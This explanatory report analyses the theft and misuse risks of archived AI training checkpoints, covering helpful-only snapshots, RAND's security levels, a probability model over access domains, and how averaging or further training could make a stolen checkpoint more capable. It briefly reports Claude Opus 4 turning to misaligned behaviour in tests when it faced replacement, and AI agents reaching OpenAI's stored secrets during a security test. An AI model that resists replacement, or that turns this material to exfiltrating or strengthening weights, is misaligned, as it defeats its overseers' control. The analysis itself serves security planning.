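# Theft and misuse risks of archived AI training checkpoints

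## What a training run leaves in storage

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, that it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. Developers of frontier models (the most capable of their time) save many checkpoints during a training run and may keep some for years, for purposes such as crash recovery and research. Some of these copies predate the training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, so they can be more dangerous in the wrong hands than the finished product.

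*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that the weights need particular protection because they are the product of everything a developer spent on a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense but still needs computing power to run the model, at a cost that RAND then put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout of its layers, but might be able to work this out from the weights.

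### From pretraining to release

Training a frontier model starts with pretraining, in which the model reads trillions of tokens and tries to predict each next one. After every batch, the training software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. It also saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals. Copies saved before the end of a training stage are called intermediate checkpoints, and the copy saved at the end of pretraining is the base model. The base model has most of the knowledge that the finished product will have, but it hasn't been trained to refuse anything. It only continues text, so if given a question, it may answer or it may produce four more questions in the same style.

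Next, in instruction training, the developer shows the model requests paired with good answers until it reliably does what a user asks. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. The grader may be a program that checks whether code runs, for example, or a second model that compares answers. A model that has gone through both stages without learning to refuse is called a helpful-only model, and it follows harmful instructions as readily as harmless ones.

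Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. The training leaves several near-final checkpoints, and the developer releases one of them.

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a "constitution", a document that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. It uses the document at various stages of training, and Claude itself generates training data from it. When a developer mixes values into training in this way, the main training run may never produce a fully skilled model without refusals, and the developer has to make one on a separate branch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes its helpful-only snapshots as models from which the company had removed safeguards and other harmlessness training. On that description, a helpful-only copy can be about as capable as the model on sale.

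In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has added safeguards that block work in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is a restricted version with the relevant safeguards lifted. Part of what makes a product safe may therefore be filters outside the weights, which a thief would not have to copy.

### Weights and full training state

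Running a model takes only its weights. Resuming its training exactly where it stopped takes more, as the notation of Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, makes plain. They write one training step as

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

where θ stands for the weights, s for the state of the optimiser (the algorithm that decides how far to move each weight), d for the batch of data and f for the update rule. A full training state has to contain θ and s, along with the position in the data and a few settings.

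The optimiser's share is large. Adam, a standard choice, keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes as that weight changes, then at each step, leaving out a small correction for the first steps,

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − ηm / (√v + ε)

The average m smooths the update direction, v adjusts the step for the usual size of the gradient, η sets the overall step size, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the averages discount old gradients, and ε prevents division by zero. A run that restarts without m and v has to rebuild them and will not follow the path the original run would have taken.

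Suppose the imaginary model has one trillion parameters, a parameter being a single weight. Stored as 16-bit numbers they take 2 bytes each, or 2 terabytes (TB) in all. That agrees with RAND's statement that frontier weights reach terabytes. For the full training state, assume that the developer trains in 16-bit precision but keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights. This is common practice because 16-bit numbers are too coarse to register very small updates: in the widely used bfloat16 format, a change of less than about 0.2 per cent of a weight's value simply rounds away. Assume also that m and v take 32 bits each. The sum per parameter is then

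2 (16-bit weight) + 4 (32-bit weight) + 4 (m) + 4 (v) = 14 bytes

and the whole comes to 14 TB.

The figure excludes gradients, which the software recomputes at each step, and assumes no compression. A developer who drops the 16-bit copy, which can be regenerated from the 32-bit copy, needs 12 TB. One who keeps the 16-bit copy but stores m and v in 8 bits each needs 8 TB.

A hundred checkpoints of this model would fill 200 TB as weights alone and 1,400 TB as full training states, so a developer has a good financial reason to strip older checkpoints down to the weights. Stripping does little for security, because a thief who only wants to run the model does not need the 12 TB removed from each checkpoint.

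### Why developers keep the copies

The most common reason to save checkpoints is recovery. A frontier run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, some of them fail, and without a recent full training state the developer would lose all progress since the start. Engineers also return to an earlier checkpoint when the training itself goes wrong. Recovery requires full training states, but only recent ones. Once training has moved on safely, a checkpoint from two months earlier has almost no value as a backup.

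Researchers who want to know when a model acquired a skill, or a tendency to deceive, have to compare checkpoints from many points in the training run. They usually need only the weights. Recreating a deleted checkpoint is expensive, so researchers have an interest in keeping copies even before they know how they will use them.

An outside checker may want evidence that a developer trained a model only on the data it declared. The direct way to get it is to save training states during the run, repeat a random sample of steps and compare the results. Liu and Sharma, who aim to make machine-learning results reproducible, consider this burdensome for both sides and propose an alternative. At every update, their software computes a short fingerprint of the weights by projecting them onto fixed vectors and hashing the result. It adds the fingerprint to a signed log whose entries each depend on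 the previous one. While training continues, it replays a random sample of steps and discards the stored states of the rest. The checker needs the initial training state, the log and the final model. On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the method multiplied running time by at most 1.19 and memory use by at most 1.11.

If this works at scale, the audit argument for keeping a large archive becomes much weaker. But the tests only went up to about 2 billion parameters, a five-hundredth of the size of the hypothetical model above. A fingerprint also only confirms that a checkpoint is genuine, so an investigator who wants to ask new questions of the model as it was halfway through training still needs the weights from that point.

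Testing for dangerous capabilities is the reason for keeping checkpoints that matters most for security. If a model declines to help with a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it lacked the knowledge or withheld it, so developers test "helpful-only" versions that do not refuse. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots, several snapshots with ordinary safety training, and the final release candidate. That is at least five versions of one model, at least two of which would comply with harmful requests. Developers have less reason to keep these versions after testing, though they may want to repeat a test on them when better methods appear.

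### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It hoped that retiring models more gently would reduce the misaligned behaviour that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to in fictional test scenarios when it faced replacement and had no other recourse. It also cited users' attachment to particular models, research on past models, and the possibility that models have morally relevant interests.

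The promise also covers models that the public never sees, if they are "deployed for significant internal use moving forward". Anthropic did not define "significant". *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, describes two internal models from the company's August 2026 risk report. One was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and meant for internal use only, so it probably qualifies. The other probably does not, because it was not expected to be widely deployed inside or outside the company.

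The commitment's text does not mention base models, intermediate checkpoints or helpful-only versions. A helpful-only version that many employees used might arguably fall under the internal-use clause, but Anthropic's stated reasons concern models that go into service and are later retired, not test versions. The commitment is therefore no basis for assuming that the company keeps these copies, and it does not require the company to delete them. It also sets no security standard for the files that the company preserves.

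In January 2026, in Claude's constitution, Anthropic added an exception to its promise to preserve model weights for extreme cases such as a legal duty to delete them. It also said that it would try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceased to exist. This addressed an objection that the blogger thezvi had passed on in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that a promise limited to the company's lifetime ties the models' fate to the company's. But the extension is worse for security, because a successor custodian would be another organisation with access to the files.

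The January wording also refers to models that Anthropic has "deployed" rather than "publicly released", so it clearly covers Claude Mythos Preview, which the original wording might not have covered. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of that model because of its capabilities and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* keeps that model available to paying users after its retirement. It makes no similar promise for other models and does not change the scope of preservation. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* still affirmed the commitment to long-term preservation. The page lists twenty retired models covered by that commitment, from Claude 1.0 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and barring the exceptions, this part of the archive can only grow.

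### Theft, misuse and RAND's scale

Stored checkpoints create two hazards. One is theft: somebody copies the files and runs the model on machines that the developer does not control, where no filter or log applies. Developers treat this as unfinished work. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 partly to improve the protection of model weights. (CNN's account, by Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the step as a pause in general releases.)

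The other hazard is misuse in place, in which an employee, contractor or automated system with legitimate access runs a dangerous checkpoint on the developer's own machines without removing any files. Ordinary access can carry this risk even without an archive. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that disabled both the blocking and the logging of harmful biological content. Removing the weights counts as theft, whatever permissions the insider had.

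RAND's report covers only theft and explicitly excludes misuse of legitimate interfaces. It sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the category each should withstand. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the attacker categories unchanged.

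| Category | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
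| OC4 | 100 specialists in several fields, one year, with state support | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, with state support | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The levels are estimates, not guarantees. RAND says a system at SL4 can "likely" thwart most standard operations by leading state attackers. It claims only that an SL5 system could plausibly thwart most of their top-priority operations, and in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach. The experts it consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

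The step from SL2 to SL3 matters a good deal for an archive because the scale first includes insiders at OC3. A developer could meet SL2 and still lack an adequate defence against a researcher who copies an old helpful-only checkpoint. RAND wrote its benchmarks for five settings: training, research, internal deployment, public access through an interface, and installation at a customer's site. Long-term storage is not listed separately, so a developer has to judge for itself which level each archived checkpoint needs.

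## How archived copies raise the chance of theft

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights and can pick whichever is easiest to reach. RAND's 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors, or methods of getting at weights, in nine categories. They include exploiting out-of-date software, cracking passwords, bribing staff, tampering with a supplier's products and, at the extreme, a military takeover of the site. One vector, "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", applies directly to archives. It covers copies that the developer does not watch or protect as carefully as the main one.

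Some of these copies are made deliberately, as backups or for local research, but the security staff either do not know about them or have not spent enough on protecting them. Others survive by accident, without anyone being aware of them. RAND's examples are checkpoints left over from training and copies that a researcher meant to keep only for a while. An attacker who steals either kind of copy avoids the main defences altogether.

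RAND's examples of this attack vector all come from outside AI. A thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Attackers got Uber's user data from database backups that the company kept in a less secure environment than its live systems. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB device in the street. It held details of security patrols, camera locations and the plans for protecting the Queen. Several companies disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them.

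Organisations clearly do lose control of secondary copies, and when they do, strong security on the main store does not help. The cases are weaker evidence about weights, because weights are much larger. RAND assumes that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. A one-trillion-parameter checkpoint of 2 TB would take nearly four and a half hours to move over a one-gigabit office connection, which should be noticeable to anyone monitoring the machine that holds the copy. But probably nobody is monitoring the machine that holds a forgotten copy.

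### Where the extra copies come from

Backups protect a developer against disk failure and accidental deletion only if they are kept apart from the original, so a backup system often has its own software, administrators and passwords. It also deletes files on its own schedule, and a backup may survive for months after an engineer deletes the checkpoint from the main store.

A developer that runs models in several parts of the world will also want replicas, full copies in other regions, because moving terabytes between continents every time a model starts would be slow. Two replicas give a burglar three buildings to choose from instead of one. They don't improve a hacker's chances if the same administrator's account controls all three data centres, because stealing that account would give the hacker the original anyway.

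Testing creates further copies. Anthropic had at least five versions of Claude Opus 4.6 alone to test. Each version has to be stored where the test software can load it, perhaps on machines that a different team maintains. After testing, the copies may remain because no one is responsible for deleting them.

Engineers also make compressed versions that store each weight in fewer bits, so that a model can run on fewer chips. At 4 bits per weight, the trillion-parameter model shrinks from 2 TB to 0.5 TB, usually with some loss of quality. The smaller file takes little more than an hour to send over the same office connection. It is also harder to find, because a search for files that match the original's contents or size will miss it.

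Researchers make temporary copies when they want to change a model without touching the original. When the experiment ends or the researcher leaves, the copy stays on a shared disk under a name no one else understands.

Finally, partners such as cloud providers, outside evaluators, and customers who run the model in their own data centres may hold copies. The developer can write security requirements into a contract but has a limited view of how partners then handle the copies. RAND lists vendors with access to information as a separate attack vector in its supply chain category.

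### Counting access domains instead of files

Some of these copies add more risk than others, and a simple probability model helps explain why. Its unit is the access domain, a set of stored copies that one compromised account or system would expose together. For example, two hundred checkpoints behind a single administrator's password form one domain, and a checkpoint on a researcher's workstation behind a different password forms another.

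Suppose that a developer has n access domains, that each has the same chance p of a theft in a given year, and that a theft from one makes a theft from another neither more nor less likely. A single domain gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. All n of them do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one theft) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

All values of p below are illustrative. RAND asked experts to rate each attack vector's feasibility from 1 to 5 for a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. Nobody can convert those scores into a yearly probability of theft for a particular archive.

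With p at 1 per cent, the chance of theft is 1 per cent for one domain and 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent, for ten. Putting 200 checkpoints into one domain leaves the chance near 1 per cent, because a thief still has to get through the same defences. (Setting n to 200 here would wrongly give 87 per cent.) The chance may rise a little, since a larger archive could attract more attackers and more employees may need access to it. The loss increases greatly, because a thief who gets in can take 200 checkpoints instead of one.

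Access domains are rarely equally strong. If their yearly chances are p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula becomes

P(at least one theft) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If the main store has a 1 per cent chance of theft and one neglected copy has a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or 10.9 per cent. If the developer spends heavily to cut the main store's risk to 0.1 per cent, the total falls only to 10.1 per cent. Deleting the neglected copy instead would cut the total to 1 per cent at almost no cost.

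| Arrangement (illustrative) | Yearly chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| One domain at 1%, holding one checkpoint | 1% |
| One domain at 1%, holding 200 checkpoints | about 1% |
| Ten domains at 1% each | 9.6% |
| Main store at 1%, neglected copy at 10% | 10.9% |
| Main store at 0.1%, neglected copy at 10% | 10.1% |
| Main store at 1%, offline archive at 0.1% | 1.1% |

The chance of theft therefore depends more on the number and weakness of the access domains than on the number of files. Scattering checkpoints over many machines increases the risk, but keeping an archive need not add much. In the last row of the table, a second store adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of theft, and an archive could plausibly be that safe. RAND notes that models in commercial use normally have to be available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. Old checkpoints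 don't serve customers, so a developer could make them its best-protected copies.

The chance of theft rises with time, much as it does with the number of domains. A store with a constant 1 per cent yearly risk has a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one theft over ten years. For the neglected copy, at 10 per cent a year, the chance is 65 per cent. Even that may be too low, because attackers learn more each year about the flaws in a forgotten machine's ageing software.

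### Shared passwords and persistent attackers

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that stores are independent, because one company's stores tend to share staff, software, suppliers and adversaries.

However the domains are connected, the chance of at least one theft is at least the chance for the riskiest domain and at most the sum of the chances for all domains. For ten domains at 1 per cent each, it lies between 1 and 10 per cent. The 9.6 per cent figure, which assumes the domains are independent, is near the top of that range, so if the individual chances are right, it can be only slightly too low but may be much too high.

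Treating domains as independent understates the chance of a theft from all of them in the same year. If ten independent domains each have a 1 per cent chance of theft a year, that chance is one in a hundred billion billion. If they share a single flaw, it could be as high as 1 per cent. In one of RAND's cases, from 2017, attackers broke into nearly 23,000 MongoDB databases and held them to ransom. The same configuration mistake had left all of them open without a password. Likewise, a developer that sets up ten checkpoint stores from one template will copy any mistake in the template to all ten.

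An attacker who targets every domain also makes their risks correlated. Suppose that a serious attacker appears in one year out of ten, and that each domain then has a 10 per cent chance of being breached. Averaged over all years, p is still 1 per cent. With ten domains, the annual chance of at least one theft is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or 6.5 per cent, which is less than the 9.6 per cent given by the simple formula. But in a year when the attacker appears, the chance of theft is 65 per cent with ten domains, compared with 10 per cent with one.

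State-backed groups can realistically be this persistent. RAND explains that they maintain and reuse their tools, so another attack takes far fewer resources than the first. A group that fails to breach the main store therefore has little reason not to try the archived copies.

Shared credentials are worse because they raise p, the chance that a given copy is stolen. Suppose the main store has a 1 per cent chance of theft, the neglected copy has a 10 per cent chance, and the neglected machine also holds a password for the main store. The chance of at least one theft is still 10.9 per cent, but the chance of a theft from the main store rises from 1 per cent to 10.9 per cent, because whoever breaks into the neglected machine can now open both. If the password worked only half the time, the main store's figure would be about 6 per cent.

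Recent events suggest that such links are common at AI developers. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) attacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI security test. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they also got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, usually meaning passwords and access keys. A few months later, thezvi's *AI #192* described how security testers had entered Anthropic's Slack, its workplace messaging system, through flaws in third-party products. OpenAI also relies on Slack. An intruder who can read a company's messages can look for passwords that employees have sent each other and learn where the company keeps things.

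To find n, the developer therefore has to work out how many stores would open if each password, supplier or piece of software were compromised, not just count storage accounts. Ten stores that all depend on one login service are a single access domain for an attacker who can break that service, and up to ten for any other attacker.

### Leaks, exposures and confirmed thefts

RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked and could not be recovered. It cites press reports about Meta's language model LLaMA in March 2023 and about a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The doubtful case is probably Mistral's, because the headline of that report put "leak" in quotation marks and called the model open source, though it also put the model's performance near that of GPT-4, then among the best models in the world.

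In 2023 Microsoft accidentally made 38 TB of confidential data public, as much data as nineteen checkpoints of the trillion-parameter model. An access token, a string of characters that works as a key to cloud storage, gave permission to more data than Microsoft had intended. RAND lists the case under configuration errors rather than extra copies, but it involved both, because the exposed data included backups of employees' workstations, which contained passwords and keys. The case did not involve stolen weights, but it shows that a single mistake can expose terabytes of data even at a company with a large security budget.

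The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This finding and RAND's can both be right, because RAND describes leaks and does not explain how either model got out. The report treats leaks separately, stating that closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, can become accessible "through theft or leakage", and its finding covers only theft. A model can leak without a break-in if someone who received the file from the developer publishes it in breach of an agreement.

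Whether weights get out through a leak or a break-in makes little difference to the public, because nobody can recall all the copies once the weights are available for download, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Leaks belong in a developer's estimate of its own risk alongside break-ins, because every person or partner with a copy is another possible source of a leak.

The finding also covers only thefts that were detected, confirmed and made public. Detection is hard because thieves copy the weights and leave the original in place. RAND reports that most advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled attackers such as state groups, operate for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but these experts are in a position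 to know.

A company that discovers a theft may prefer to keep quiet about it because of how customers and investors might react. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked possible improvements to AI security by importance. Better sharing of threat information and incident reports came second, behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from some of the recommendations, though this interest has more to do with testing and audits than with incident reporting. The ranking suggests that existing reporting channels are poor, but it is not evidence that anyone has concealed a theft.

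Even if every theft were detected, a record of no thefts would leave much doubt about the true risk, because there are so few frontier developers. Five developers observed for three years, for example, would give only 15 developer-years of data. If each had a 1 per cent chance of theft per year, the chance of seeing no thefts would be 0.99¹⁵, or 86 per cent. If the yearly chance were 10 per cent, the chance of seeing none would still be 21 per cent. A clean record would therefore favour the lower rate by about four to one, but it could not rule out the higher one. If half of all thefts went undetected, the 21 per cent would rise to 46 per cent, and a clean record would be even weaker evidence of a low rate.

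As of early December 2026, there still appears to have been no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, although the year saw serious intrusions. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reported that the attack on Hugging Face exposed internal datasets and user credentials. In late October, thezvi judged that the important break-ins so far had done no major damage because testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of them, but thezvi did not expect that luck to last.

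There is more evidence of weak defences than of theft. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Brianna Rosen, a critic and former White House security official who has studied both companies, similarly said that neither was fully at SL3.

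The same article says that Anthropic admitted in its August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the required level. The admission is more credible than the anonymous ratings because a company has little to gain from inventing its own weaknesses, though the claim about competitors is easier for Anthropic to make.

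Ratings like these presumably describe the systems that a company knows it has to protect. A forgotten checkpoint may be no better protected than an ordinary office computer, whatever the company's overall security level. In that case, not only a state but also a lone criminal or a disgruntled employee with little hope of getting into the main store might be able to steal it.

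## What an intermediate checkpoint is worth to a thief

Most files in an archive are unfinished models, so the damage from a theft depends on how much of the final model's ability they already have. The best evidence comes from open models whose makers publish checkpoints from the whole run. The research group EleutherAI did this in 2023 with Pythia, a family of small models, publishing checkpoints from 154 points in training. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo series is more useful today. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on its latest generation, comes with all the intermediate checkpoints and the training data.

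### Scores along the training run

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo checkpoints on 7,000 everyday tasks, such as glazing nuts in a slow cooker. Each checkpoint receives a goal, a list of materials and a number of steps, and writes the instructions. A second model then checks for mistakes serious enough to make the procedure fail, and the score is the percentage of procedures with no such mistakes. The tasks are harmless, but much of what a thief might want from a model is also step-by-step instruction.

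| Point in training | OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 12.4 | 17.2 |
| 10% | 16.0 | 22.0 |
| 20% | 17.8 | 24.0 |
| 40% | 17.9 | 25.5 |
| 60% | 22.0 | 26.9 |
| 80% | 21.5 | 30.9 |
| 100% | 21.6 | 31.0 |
| After mid-training (further training on selected data) | 24.9 | 38.3 |
| After post-training (instruction training and reinforcement learning) | 30.2 | 43.2 |

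The larger model had reached half of its final score after a tenth of its pretraining. The rest of pretraining added 9 points, and the two later stages added 12.

A checkpoint with half the finished model's score is probably worth less than half as much to a thief. A model that gets one procedure in five right is of little use to somebody who can't tell which one is right. Long procedures are also harder. Chang and colleagues found that, across seven finished models, each extra step cut the odds of a flawless answer by about 20 per cent.

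The proportion also depends heavily on the test. *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024) reports scores for the Chinese model Baichuan2 on C-Eval, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. After 220 billion tokens the model scored 23.9 per cent, no better than guessing, so by this measure the checkpoint was worth nothing to a thief. After ten times as many tokens it scored 55.0 per cent.

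Frontier developers don't publish such curves, but an early checkpoint of a very large run may still be a strong model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A trillion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, a tenth of an assumed 20 trillion, has used about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is around ten times the compute needed to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens.

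### Learning-rate decay and mid-training

Many developers hold the learning rate, which scales the size of each weight update, constant for most of pretraining and then shrink it. Large updates speed up learning but make the weights repeatedly overshoot a good solution, and smaller updates let them settle. Nvidia trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on 25 trillion tokens and decayed the learning rate over the last 5 trillion. A checkpoint saved before the decay scores lower than it could, given what the model has already learned.

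A thief with several neighbouring checkpoints can make up much of the difference by averaging them. Suppose that four consecutive checkpoints each add one update, u₁ to u₄, to the same starting weights θ₀. Their average is

θ₀ + u₁ + ¾u₂ + ½u₃ + ¼u₄

The later updates have less effect, much as they would if the developer had reduced the step size. *WSM* (2025) uses this similarity to imitate various decay schedules. The match is approximate because real decay would also have changed the later updates themselves.

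Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints seems to work in practice. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) found that averaged checkpoints from training at a constant learning rate could match a model whose learning rate had been decayed. The released base model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints and beat each of them. Averaging requires only arithmetic on the files and no training, so a run of neighbouring checkpoints is worth more to a thief than any one of them.

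Checkpoints have to be close together in training for averaging them to help. Averaging Baichuan2's 1,980-billion-token and 2,200-billion-token checkpoints raised the C-Eval score from 55.0 to 56.7 per cent. Averaging the 2,200-billion-token checkpoint with the 220-billion-token one lowered the score to 25.3 per cent.

Mid-training can make a much bigger difference. It continues pretraining on selected data rich in mathematics, code and worked instructions. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the how-to score doubled from 17.7 to 35.5. Some of that gain may come from longer answers, which the grading model tends to score higher. The average answer grew from 76 to 95 tokens, which might explain four or five of the 18 points, based on Chang and colleagues' estimate of the bias. Even so, a thief who took the OLMo 2 checkpoint from just before mid-training would have missed much of the final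 model's ability. But a thief could imitate mid-training, since the Allen Institute publishes its data mixtures.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it better at using what it learned in pretraining. The answer affects how much a stolen base model is worth. Much of the argument turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

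pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. To check for lucky guesses, the team read a base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of them. They concluded that after reinforcement learning, the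 models needed fewer attempts to find solutions they could already produce.

Later work partly supports this. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the versions they started from, on physics and mathematics. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to any score. The rest of the gain came from finishing within the token limit and making fewer mistakes. However, the starting models had already learned to reason at length, so the result is weaker evidence about a base model fresh from pretraining.

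There are also clear counterexamples. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the puzzles in an artificial set, even with 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. The gains are smaller on ordinary benchmarks. With 128 attempts per problem, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) still found a 5 per cent improvement on a programming test, but only 1.2 per cent on a mathematics competition.

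Studies of the models' internals have done little to settle the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that appeared only after reinforcement learning. One of them responds to the stock phrase that introduces a final answer, which sounds more like a new writing habit than a new skill. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models internally represent arithmetic errors and found that the training changed the models' outputs but not these representations.

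In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) attribute the narrowing to the order of training. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to pretraining checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, pass@32 rose along with pass@1. The narrowing appeared only when they fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also started from base models in their mathematics experiments and still saw narrowing. Also, 32 attempts may be too few to reveal a crossover, which sometimes takes hundreds.

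Whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities seems to depend on the task. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained tiny models on artificial problems of 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning did not raise pass@128 on problems of that length, but training on problems of 11 to 14 operations raised it on harder ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise calls the general question ill-posed. It argues that the result depends on whether the model has the component skills and ever combines them into a complete solution that the training can reward.

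*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that better component skills can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a base model gets each right 60 per cent of the time. It completes the task about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95 per cent, the model completes the task 36 per cent of the time. A thief who stole the base model would hardly ever get it to complete the task, even though it already had every component skill.

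If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing ability, a stolen base model already has nearly all of that ability, and the thief can draw it out by trying many times. This only works if the thief can recognise a success. A hacker can run attack code to see whether it works, but somebody who wants a recipe for a pathogen would have to test each version in a laboratory. If reinforcement learning adds new ability, the thief must repeat the training, which requires chips, suitable tasks and reliable graders.

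These studies used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on problems with short, checkable answers. None of them measured what reinforcement learning contributes to a frontier model that works on a computer for hours. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that training on extended interaction might produce new abilities. A reasonable guess is that a frontier base model has most of the final model's knowledge but considerably less of its skill at long tasks.

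A thief may be able to repeat the training even from an early copy. Bansal and colleagues took a checkpoint that had been trained on 4 of its eventual 50 billion tokens and raised its score on school mathematics from about 2 to 18 per cent, although some runs on such early checkpoints failed. The method worked less well on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy pretraining increased the gain more than quadrupling the model's size did. An early checkpoint's value to such a thief therefore depends partly on what data it was trained on.

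### When the earlier copy is the better one

A thief who plans to train the model further may do better with an intermediate checkpoint than with the final one. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a series of checkpoints from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, adjusting the learning rate for each. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on one set of conversations, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3 per cent lower on following instructions, and about 2 per cent lower on a reasoning test, than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint.

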